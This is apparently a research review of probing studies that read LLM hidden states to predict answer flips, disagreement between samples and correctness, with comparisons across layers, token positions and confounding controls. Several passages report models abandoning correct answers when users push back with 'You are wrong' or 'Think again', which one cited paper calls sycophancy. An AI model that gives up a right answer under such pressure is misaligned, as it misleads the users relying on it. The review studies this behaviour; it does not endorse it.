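Researchers can use a probe to try to predict whether a model will change the answer it has just given in a conversation. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, first measured how answers change when the user writes "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" on nine successive turns. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1% under "Think again". In a control on 500 questions, repeating the question without these follow-ups changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points.

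They modelled the drift with two probabilities: p_TF, that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and p_FT, that a wrong answer becomes right. If a is the current accuracy, the next turn's accuracy is

a′ = (1 − p_TF) · a + p_FT · (1 − a)

Accuracy stops changing when a′ = a, which gives a long-run value of p_FT / (p_TF + p_FT). For GPT-4.1-nano under "You are wrong", this value was 21.8%, compared with a first-turn accuracy of 31.5%. Lee uses the same expression as a break-even point, where a challenge raises accuracy if the model starts below it and lowers accuracy if the model starts above it.

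These averages don't show which answers will change, so He and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, again with MathQA. The model answered with a single letter. At each turn, they recorded the last token's state at every layer and labelled it by whether the answer changed on the next turn. They balanced the two labels, used ridge regression (a linear fit that penalizes large weights) to train the probes on 80% of the examples, and tested them on the rest.

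For "Think again", the score rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3, then stayed at 0.88 to 0.89 up to layer 25. For "You are wrong", it reached 0.58 by layer 5 and varied between 0.51 and 0.55 in higher layers. "Are you sure?" produced too few changes to train a probe. He and colleagues describe these scores as accuracy in their method but as predicted probabilities in their plot. They are more likely accuracy, since the average predicted probability would normally stay near 0.5 on balanced data. The results come from one model and one dataset, without error bars, so scores of 0.51 to 0.58 may be no better than chance.

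### A signal complete by layer 3

He and colleagues did not identify what information the probe uses at layer 3, so any explanation is an inference. That information is unlikely to be the result of solving the problem again, because layer 3 is only about a tenth of the way through the network, and Gupta and colleagues found in other models that the choice among multiple-choice options settles in the second half.

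A more plausible candidate is the visible history of the conversation. By the later turns, the prompt contains several copies of "Think again" and all the letters the model has already given, and attention heads in the first few layers could carry this information to the last token. Similarly, when Aamir and Bin Adil tested their method on the easy task of detecting whether the prompt contained a challenge, it reached an AUROC of 1.00 at layer 1 or 2.

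The history could also explain why the two follow-ups gave such different curves. If Gemma often changes its answer at the first "Think again" and then keeps the new one, the number of turns so far would predict most changes. If "You are wrong" causes changes throughout the conversation, the number of turns would predict little. The accuracy equation from He and colleagues uses the same two probabilities at every turn and fits their results well. But it describes average accuracy in other models, so it doesn't rule out this pattern in Gemma.

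The split between training and test data could also explain the result. He and colleagues describe splitting the data by labelled example rather than by question. If turns from the same conversation ended up in both sets, the probe could have learned which questions tend to produce changes. Predicting changes from the turn number and earlier letters alone, and holding out whole questions for testing, would help separate these explanations.

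Aamir and Bin Adil found almost no signal in two small models when they held out whole questions. They read the state just before the model's second answer, as a forecast requires. Their best AUROC for predicting a change from right to wrong was 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at layer 5 of 28, and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B, at layer 10 of 16. They repeated the analysis with 20 shuffles of the labels, which gave a chance threshold of 0.57 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama.

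*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher scores for Gemma 3 4B, the model that He and colleagues used. Probes separated correct answers that the model abandoned from those it kept, with high accuracy in early layers and 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. The example dialogues include the second answer, so if a probe reads activations from after that answer, it detects a change that has already happened. The places where probes were most accurate were not the best places to intervene. Probes on MLP blocks reached 97.3% accuracy, but steering with them lowered the model's accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 39.6%, while steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%.

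How well a probe can predict a model's second answer in advance depends on what the model writes before giving that answer. Lee asked models multiple-choice questions, challenged their answers without giving a reason, and let them reply in up to 96 or 1,024 tokens before reading their final choice. Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers with the shorter limit and 43.2% with the longer one, although its states at the end of the challenge were the same in both cases.

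Lee also trained a probe on those states to tell which wrong answers the model would correct, then used the probe to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67, depending on the layer. With long replies it was between 0.41 and 0.49, no better than guessing. Since the states had not changed, the reply itself must have changed which answers flipped. So when a model reasons before answering, part of the computation that determines a flip may happen at tokens generated after the prompt. This matters less for He and colleagues' probes, because their model replied with a single letter.

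### Framing in mental-health prompts

In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) extended layer-by-layer probing to open-ended replies. They wrote 653 scenarios in six framings and gave them to seven models, the largest of which was Gemma-9B. In the basic version of one scenario, the user feels "emotionally unsettled lately". Another version presents the same concern as a clinical note that begins "Patient reports", and a third adds a worry about relationships and daily life. These versions are only roughly equivalent, so some change in the reply may be appropriate.

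The researchers sorted the replies by whether they stayed close to what the user had written or added interpretation. In Gemma-9B, the share that added interpretation rose from 35% for the basic version to 96% for the clinical note. Mentioning a mental-health support setting had no significant effect across the models.

The probes predicted this type of reply from the residual stream at each layer. Bedoui and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario in the same part of the data during ordinary cross-validation. In a harder test, they trained on five framings and tested on the sixth. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across models. In a separate control, a classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored higher, at 0.89 to 0.94. Scores for individual depths ranged from about 0.52 to 0.69. Gemma-2B scored highest in the middle layers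 and Phi-3.5 in deeper ones, while scores for the two Qwen models varied fairly little with depth.

The probes read the last token of the reply, so they classify text that the model has already written. They can show at which layers the type of reply is readable at that token, but not where the framing first affected the reply. The label also describes a single reply, not whether two framings led to different replies, so it measures consistency only indirectly.

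### Why the depths differ

The depth profiles differ between the studies. Yang and colleagues found the signal from about a third of the network onwards, He and colleagues found it almost complete after a tenth, and Bedoui and colleagues found no common pattern. Part of the difference comes from what the teams probed. Yang and colleagues tested the output of one component at a time, while the other two teams tested the residual stream, where a signal that enters at layer 3 stays readable at later layers unless something cancels it. He and colleagues' flat curve therefore shows at what depth the signal reached the last token, but not which later components use it. Probing individual components for the same signal could produce a quite different profile.

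The probes also predict different things. A change on the next turn may depend on the conversation's history, which is available to the first layers, while agreement between answers to paraphrased prompts depends on how the model processes two prompts in separate runs.

Yang and colleagues' result is therefore closest to that of Kang and colleagues, whose study of prompt layouts also compared pairs of equivalent prompts. Kang and colleagues' best layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually fell between 10 and 18, and Yang and colleagues' probes become accurate at layer 11 of a network with the same number of layers. Results from two different methods suggest that, in Llama models of this size, signs of disagreement between equivalent prompts become readable at the last token about a third of the way through the network.

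## Probes that predict disagreement between samples, by layer and token position

Repeated samples from the same prompt start from the same internal states, so a probe on those states can predict how much the answers will vary but not which sample will give which answer.

### Semantic entropy

The usual label for this spread is semantic entropy, which for K groups of answers with the same meaning is

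H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Here p_k is the share of samples in group k. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

Suppose that ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 if all are identical to ln 10, or about 2.30, if all are different. In the example, 21 + 1 = 22 of the 45 pairs of samples agree, so the pairwise consistency is 0.49.

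The formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct, so the result is 0.80 whether the group of seven is right, the single answer is right or all ten are wrong. Semantic entropy is therefore a label for agreement, while most work on detecting errors from internal states uses labels for correctness. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy, since an answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from about 60% of sets of ten.

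### Reading the spread from one state

Drawing ten samples for every question takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether a linear probe could predict from a single run how much the samples would differ in meaning. For each question, they let the model write its most likely answer and saved its internal states. They then drew ten samples at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They chose the threshold that kept the entropies in each group as close as possible to the group's average. Splitting the questions into equal halves instead gave similar results.

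"Semantic Entropy Probes" reports short-answer experiments with Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini on four sets of factual questions. For each layer, one probe was trained to predict disagreement between samples from the last token of the prompt, and another from the last token of the answer, just before the end marker. At the end of the answer, the AUROC generally rose with depth and reached 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. The AUROC was only slightly lower at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

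High probe scores in the last layers are unsurprising when answers are short. The final-layer state at the last prompt token determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, and for an answer of one or two words, those probabilities largely determine how much the samples disagree. High scores in earlier layers are more informative because the model has not yet turned the state into word probabilities.

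Probes on early layers can also score well by predicting entropy from the form of the question, without any information about the model's knowledge. On biomedical questions, the probes for Llama-2-7B did very well from the first layers onwards. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the many yes-or-no questions in that set, whose answers can have only two meanings and so tend to have low entropy.

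One experiment tested whether the probe tracked the variation in meaning between sampled answers itself, by giving Llama-2-7B trivia questions together with a passage that contained the answer. The average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages. A control with an irrelevant passage of the same length would have shown whether the longer prompt alone lowers the predictions.

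When the two 70B models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, answered in full sentences, the AUROC more often peaked in intermediate layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that states near the output mostly serve to predict the next token. In a sentence, that token often depends more on grammar or phrasing than on the uncertain fact. For example, a model may name different capitals for the same country across samples but begin every answer with "The". This explanation works best for the last prompt token. At the end of the answer, the next token is an end marker whether the answer is short or long, so predicting it can't easily explain a difference between the two.

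### Agreement and correctness at different depths

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the most likely answer was correct. For their summary comparisons, they combined the five neighbouring layers with the highest average AUROC, choosing them separately for each kind of probe. The table gives the middle layer of each group as a relative depth.

| Model and answer length | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
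|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, short | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, short | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-70B, long | 0.98 | 0.41 |

In three of the six rows, the correctness probe did best much earlier in the network than the entropy probe on the same model and questions. The best layers for the entropy probes were near the output even for long answers, so the intermediate peaks in those experiments cannot have been much higher than the scores of the last layers. The depths are only approximate, because a group of five layers can win by a tiny margin when the curve is flat. The paper also doesn't specify whether the AUROC used to choose the entropy probes' layers was for predicting entropy or for detecting wrong answers.

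It was also easier to predict whether entropy was high or low than whether an answer was correct. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to entropy being a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that probes on later layers gave better predictions. Shi and colleagues let a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters search the web before answering questions that require several facts. They drew 20 answers per question and trained probes on layers 7, 14 and 28 to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low. Questions marked easy, medium and hard had heavily overlapping numbers of distinct answers, so the probes were probably not just detecting the marked difficulty. Three layers are too few to show where performance peaks, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that any layer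 is best in general.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) challenges the use of entropy as a stand-in for correctness. Its method combines the scores of an entropy probe and a correctness probe to decide when a model should decline to answer. Both probes are trained on the last prompt token, and the best layer for each is chosen by cross-validation on the training data. A correctness probe might catch some errors that an entropy probe must miss, such as the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues describe, where every sample gives the same wrong answer.

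### From the prompt to the answer

All samples from a prompt share one entropy value, but they can differ in correctness. They also share the same hidden state at the last prompt token, so if 15 samples are right and 15 are wrong, a probe on that state cannot distinguish them. Tokens within the answer should therefore matter more for predicting correctness than for predicting agreement.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, mapped correctness across layers and token positions in two Mistral-7B and two Llama-3-8B models. They let the models write freely and looked for the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change the answer's correctness if altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

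Probes did well immediately after the prompt, less well as the reply began, and best at the exact answer tokens. The score rose again towards the end of the reply but stayed below that peak. On trivia, pronoun and mathematics questions, the AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of both models was 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question, 0.83 to 0.95 at the last exact answer token, and 0.71 to 0.86 at the last token of the reply. The probe at each position used the layer that did best on validation data, usually a middle or later one. On mathematics questions, the AUROC in both models was at least 0.20 higher at the exact answer than at the end of the question.

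*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that the signal for correctness comes from key tokens of the question, through attention, in some cases and from the answer itself in others. The study blocked attention to those question tokens in 12 models and observed how the probe's predictions changed, in order to separate the two sources. Two sources would fit the two peaks that Orgad and colleagues found, one just after the prompt and one at the answer.

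Orgad and colleagues then came closer to measuring agreement. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes on the model's most likely answer to recognize each pattern. Across the four models, the AUROC was:

- 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers
- 0.81 to 0.88 for questions where at least half of the answers were correct
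- 0.61 to 0.68 for questions where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common
- 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer.

These labels mix agreement with correctness, but the probes detected a wide spread much better than a near-tie. This is a serious weakness for studying consistency, because the answer changes most easily between samples when there is a near-tie.

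The linear probes' low scores on near-ties and repeated errors don't prove that the states lack the information. The states might vary mainly along one line, with stable right answers at one end and many different answers at the other. A linear probe's output can be highest at either end of that line, but not in the middle. If near-ties and repeated errors lie in the middle, the probe will detect them poorly even if the states place them there precisely. A nonlinear probe would help test this.

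Orgad and colleagues also used their correctness probe to pick one of the 30 answers sampled for each question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including some where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The exact answer tokens therefore carry information that distinguishes right from wrong samples for the same prompt. Because the samples' text already differs at those tokens, the signal may come from how the model processes each candidate answer rather than from information present before generation.

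*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) also found correctness easier to predict from the answer than from the prompt. On trivia questions, a probe on Llama-3.2-3B reached an AUROC of 0.77 using only the prompt's tokens and 0.87 using only the answer's. Using both gave only 0.82, probably because averaging over all tokens diluted the answer's stronger signal.

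### Tokens where the answer is still open

When a model reasons before answering, the spread of possible answers changes as it writes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, single tokens that would lead to a very different outcome if the model wrote a likely alternative. They started from GPT-3.5's most likely reply. At each position, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. The distribution of final answers at position t is then

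o_t = Σ_w p(w) · o_{t,w}

where p(w) is the probability of writing token w at that position, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers if the model does so. A statistical model looked for abrupt changes in o_t along the reply. The method needs about a million tokens per question, so they analysed only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

In one question, the model had to identify an actress. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely final answer until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Confidence in the leading answer was about 40% at the first token of the reply and nearly 100% at the last. Such abrupt changes occurred in none of the coin-flip puzzles, 27% to 43% of the mathematics and knowledge questions, and 63% of the puzzles about joining the last letters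 of names. Some occurred at words or numbers that state a fact, and others at seemingly unimportant tokens such as an opening parenthesis.

Because of forking tokens, uncertainty about the final answer depends partly on how much of the output the model has already sampled. Suppose the model writes "Mia" or "Robin" with equal probability and each name always leads to a different final answer. The entropy of the final answer is ln 2 (0.69 nats) before the name and 0 after it. On average, sampling another token lowers this entropy or leaves it unchanged, and the average drop equals the mutual information between the token and the final answer.

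The label in Kossen and colleagues' study is always the spread among answers sampled from the prompt, even when the probe reads the end of an answer. That answer has already been generated, so the probe has to recover the uncertainty that existed before it. Attention heads can carry this information forward from earlier positions, and the answer's wording may also give clues. High scores at the end of an answer therefore don't mean that the outcome is still undecided at that point.

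Bigelow and colleagues did not use internal states, so their method can identify the token at which an answer changes, but not the layer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, used hidden activations to predict a model's uncertainty. They also found that, during step-by-step reasoning, the more uncertain the model was at a token, the easier it was to steer by changing its activations there. This suggests that interventions are most likely to change an answer before the outcome is settled, whichever layer they target.

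*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's later behaviour is often uncertain at first and becomes settled as the model writes. The study measured the probability of each later behaviour by resampling after every reasoning step. Activations at intermediate steps contained a strong signal about these probabilities. The features that carried this signal differed from those that earlier work had used for steering.

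Probes can predict some decisions before the model begins reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained probes on activations from just before generation to predict whether a model would call an external tool. Steering with vectors computed from those activations reversed some of the decisions in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and in most cases it also lengthened the written reasoning. The choice to use a tool may depend less on intermediate results than the answer to a question that requires several facts. In Lee's experiment with challenged answers, by contrast, activations from the prompt stopped predicting which answers would flip once the model could write a long reply.

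The whole course of a model's reasoning can help predict whether its answer is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarizes how uncertainty changes over a reply, using features such as its slope and how closely it follows a straight line. Across five models and two sets of reasoning problems, these features predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.807. A probe at a single token position could use this pattern only if attention had carried the information to that position.

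### Signals spread over heads and layers

The attention patterns that van Dijk studied offer a way to compare individual heads. The detector measures how far a head's distribution of attention weights, P, is from an even one:

D = ln T − H(P)

Here T is the number of tokens available to the head and H(P) is the entropy of the weights. With eight tokens, D is 0 if the head weights them equally and ln 8, or 2.08, if it puts all its weight on one. The detector averages D over the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per head. A logistic regression that favours solutions with few heads uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct. For Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across four sets of questions.

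Middle layers contributed the most selected heads, though the margin varied by model. The middle third of the layers held 54% of the selected heads in Llama, 46% in Mistral and 36% in Qwen, where the last third held the same share. An even spread would put 33% in each third.

On trivia questions with Llama, the AUROC was 0.858 with all heads and 0.872 without the 50 that the regression had weighted most heavily. Leaving out every head in the middle third lowered it only to 0.844. Other heads evidently carry much of the same information. This test removes a head's number from the detector's input but leaves the language model unchanged, so it doesn't show which heads the model needs to answer correctly.

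The evidence that the signal is concentrated on factual words is weaker. Van Dijk reports that named entities had a higher average D than other content words and made up 73% of the words in the top 1%. But named entities were 67% of all words in the answers (961 of 1,445). The top 1% contains only about 15 words, so 11 were named entities where chance would give 10. Stop words such as "the" were absent from the top 1%, which is expected because the data included only 33 of them.

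Length may also contribute to the scores, because ln T grows with the number of available tokens. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36, or 0.64 if the detector treats shorter answers as more likely to be correct.

In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared single layers with a combination of layers. Drawing on the theory of stable systems, they expected answers based on solid knowledge to survive small disturbances, and errors to occur where a small disturbance changes the outcome. They disturbed the prompts by replacing or inserting words, and the internal states by adding noise. They then used a small non-linear network to estimate from the states of three layers whether the model could answer correctly.

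The network is trained on labels for whether answers are correct, not whether they are consistent. The training objective also penalizes the network if its confidence doesn't fall as the disturbance grows, and the network receives the size of the disturbance as an input. The smooth fall in confidence that Luan and colleagues observed therefore confirms that the training worked, but is not independent evidence that wrong answers come from unstable states.

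They also compared layers in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Falcon-7B. The best single layer varied by model, and later layers were mostly better than the first few. Combining layers beat the best single layer in every model, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. These gains are in area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common correct answers are, so they are not comparable with differences in AUROC.

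The same happens with an unrelated property, the number of tokens remaining in a reply, which *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict. Their error fell mostly in the middle third of the network and levelled off in the last third, but a probe trained on all layers together did better than any single-layer probe. Earlier work on another model had found layers 8 to 15 most informative, and the paper concludes that the best layer depends on the setup.

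Combining layers helps partly because a linear probe on both h₁₀ and h₂₀ can use the difference h₂₀ − h₁₀, which in the residual stream is exactly what layers 11 to 20 have added. A probe on h₂₀ alone has access only to the total. Combining layers can also average out noise, and it gives the probe more weights to fit, so a gain of a few points doesn't by itself prove that different layers hold different information.

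There is therefore little evidence that any one layer is best for predicting disagreement between samples. The best layer depends on whether the probe predicts agreement or correctness, on the length of the answer and on the token position, and neighbouring layers often perform similarly. A layer may also be best for reasons that are not specific to what the probe predicts. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a method that picks a layer for detecting wrong answers. The study also tested how well probes on the selected layers and their neighbours could distinguish categories such as athletes, buildings and films, and concluded from the results that the selected layer is where the model encodes abstract meaning. If so, probes may detect correctness best at that layer only because they detect most features of the text's meaning best there.

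## What a probe may be reading instead of consistency

A probe can predict consistency from something that is only correlated with it. For example, a small edit flips an answer most easily when two options have similar probabilities, so a probe that detects only low confidence will also predict flips. That probe will score best at the layer where confidence is easiest to read, which may not be where flips arise.

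Besides confidence, a probe may rely on the difficulty or topic of the question, surface features of the prompt such as its length and vocabulary, or patterns that hold only in one dataset. Each possibility needs a separate control, and researchers have applied such controls mostly to probes that predict whether an answer is correct.

### Output confidence

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see its output probabilities, so a probe adds information only if it predicts something that those probabilities do not. A partial correlation checks this. If s is the probe's score, y the property it should predict and c the model's confidence, then

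r(s, y | c) = [r(s, y) − r(s, c) · r(y, c)] / √[(1 − r(s, c)²)(1 − r(y, c)²)]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. Suppose that the score correlates with the property at 0.5 and with confidence at 0.8, and that confidence correlates with the property at 0.6. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.48) / (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04, so nearly all of the probe's apparent success came from confidence.

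In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) applied this control to 14 models from six families. The probes predicted the loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Carmichael controlled for the highest next-token probability and the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2 124M, these controls reduced the rank correlation between probe score and loss from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 44%. Across the 14 models, the drop averaged 60.3% and ranged from 43.8% to 75.8%.

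The choice of target explains part of the drop. When the most likely token is also the right one, the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence. The 60% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to probes for wrong answers or answer flips, which may overlap less with confidence.

The highest probability also omits much of the information in the output. Adding the entropy of the next-token distribution as a further control lowered GPT-2's correlation to 0.211. In a separate test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer's activations and controlled for its predictions as well as for the first two quantities. A probe at layer 8 of 12 still had a correlation of 0.140. A middle layer of GPT-2 therefore carries some information about errors that this network could not recover from the final layer.

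The correlation that remains after the control depends heavily on the model. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the control, Mistral's correlation reached 0.313 at layer 22, but no layer of Llama exceeded 0.12. In the 12 models that kept a clearer signal, the relative depth of the best layer ranged from 0.18 to 0.81. Llama 3.1 8B is also the base of the model in which Kang and colleagues found their clearest link between internal distance and consistency. The two studies have different targets, so Llama's low correlation doesn't undermine that link, but it makes a confidence control especially important for probes on this model.

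A probe can also predict errors well but add almost nothing to the information in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compares a baseline built from output information with the same baseline plus the hidden states. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. Yet the hidden states alone predicted errors better on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions. Knowing which identifier was involved already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

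### Difficulty and topic

Models make more errors on hard questions, so a probe can predict errors by separating hard questions from easy ones. A second model's states also reflect a question's topic and difficulty, but they contain nothing about what happened inside the first model. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used a second model's states as a control in *Masked by Consensus*. They took the states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each question and trained probes to predict one model's correctness from either its own states or another model's.

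On the full test sets, a model's own states gave little or no advantage over another model's. The other model's states worked about as well for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. A probe that seems to detect whether a model knows something may therefore mainly detect the kind of question being asked.

However, pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on the second model's states could do well by detecting whether the second model would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. On mathematical questions, they had no consistent advantage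 at any depth.

This second comparison favours a model's own states. Where the two models disagree, one succeeds and the other fails, so a probe that has learned to use signs that the other model will succeed ranks those questions backwards. The 5% may therefore overstate how much information each model's states contain about its own success.

### The words of the prompt

A classifier given only the text of the prompt is a more direct control. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses four of them. One uses the words of the question, another uses numerical features of the text, and two more add the subject area and a human label for expected difficulty. The study then measures how much more accurate a probe is than the best of the four.

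The dataset's 784 questions include some about obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that small models usually get wrong. Without these, most errors would be on questions about events after the training data ended, and a recent year in the question would nearly be enough to predict the label. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on hidden states was 2.4 points more accurate than the best text classifier on all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on those about earlier events. It was 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions. All three differences were within the variation between test folds.

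The result does not hold for every model. On two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 and 21.3 points, while those of Qwen3-1.7B added 4.4 and 9.6. Size does not explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. The study suggests that Llama's training is responsible, since it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Refusals counted as errors in these tests, but they accounted for only about 17% of Llama's advantage.

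Probes that separated refusals from wrong answers beat the text classifiers by 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 in Llama on the original questions. Unlike correctness, a refusal is part of the model's own behaviour, so the final states must contain whatever determines how the refusal begins. The study multiplied the Qwen probe's weights by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with a state. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", the first word of the usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe was largely detecting the next word, which is why it passed the control for the prompt's wording. It might add little to the output probabilities, which also show that word.

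### Patterns of one dataset

A probe may also learn a regularity that holds only in the dataset it was trained on. Testing it on held-out questions from that dataset doesn't reveal this, because the regularity holds for them too. To control for this, researchers can test the probe on another dataset without retraining it.

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, trained probes on Llama-3-8B to predict correctness on TriviaQA, using the last token of the answer. Chauhan then tested them on held-out TriviaQA questions and on SelfAware, a set of questions that have no answer. The AUROCs were:

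| Layer (of 32) | TriviaQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

On TriviaQA, scores varied little across layers, and the last layer scored slightly higher than the others. A researcher who chose the layer by its TriviaQA score would therefore have picked the last one, which did worst on SelfAware. After correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance on SelfAware, and the lower end of its interval was 0.51.

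SelfAware is an unusually hard test of transfer because the label changes meaning. On TriviaQA, a response is correct if it gives the right fact, whereas a response to an unanswerable question is correct if it says that there is no answer. The estimates are also imprecise, because Llama-3-8B gave only 36 correct responses to 500 unanswerable questions.

How well correctness probes transfer between sets of ordinary factual questions varies by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat the majority guess by 18.9 points on average within a dataset and by 15.2 points on a new one. Probes on Gemma 2 2B had the largest lead of the three models within a dataset, and those on Qwen3-1.7B had a small one, but on new data both did worse than the majority guess on average.

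Such a probe might instead detect whether the model is recalling anything from its training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) distinguished errors that come from false associations learned in training from errors with no such basis. The hidden states for the baseless errors formed separate clusters, while those for false associations largely overlapped with those for correct answers. A probe for recall would therefore appear to detect correctness on data where most errors are baseless, but would fail where most come from false associations.

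### Several answers to one question

The best evidence that probes detect more than the output shows comes from comparing answers to the same question, which all share its difficulty and wording. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score S ranks candidate answers to a question q:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, right) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of pairs)

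Each pair has one right and one wrong answer. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on the output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The probe did better than all three for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's, ranging from 14% higher in Llama to 57% higher in Gemma.

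One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates, so it ordered all eight pairs correctly, compared with three for the answer probabilities. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples contained it.

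No person, company or other entity appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the answers during training. But the comparison between the probe and the output scores is still uneven, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. A classifier trained on the three output scores with the same labels would be a fairer baseline.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether hidden states predict success before a model states an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It reasoned in writing about logic puzzles whose answer was "True", "False" or "Unknown". Kirin used the states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded replies that stated an answer within those tokens. A probe on these states predicted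 whether the eventual answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far.

Token probabilities are a weak baseline here because they carry little information about the puzzle. In a second test with 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof. This baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). One of the six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle, so this baseline is harder to beat than one that could be used in practice.

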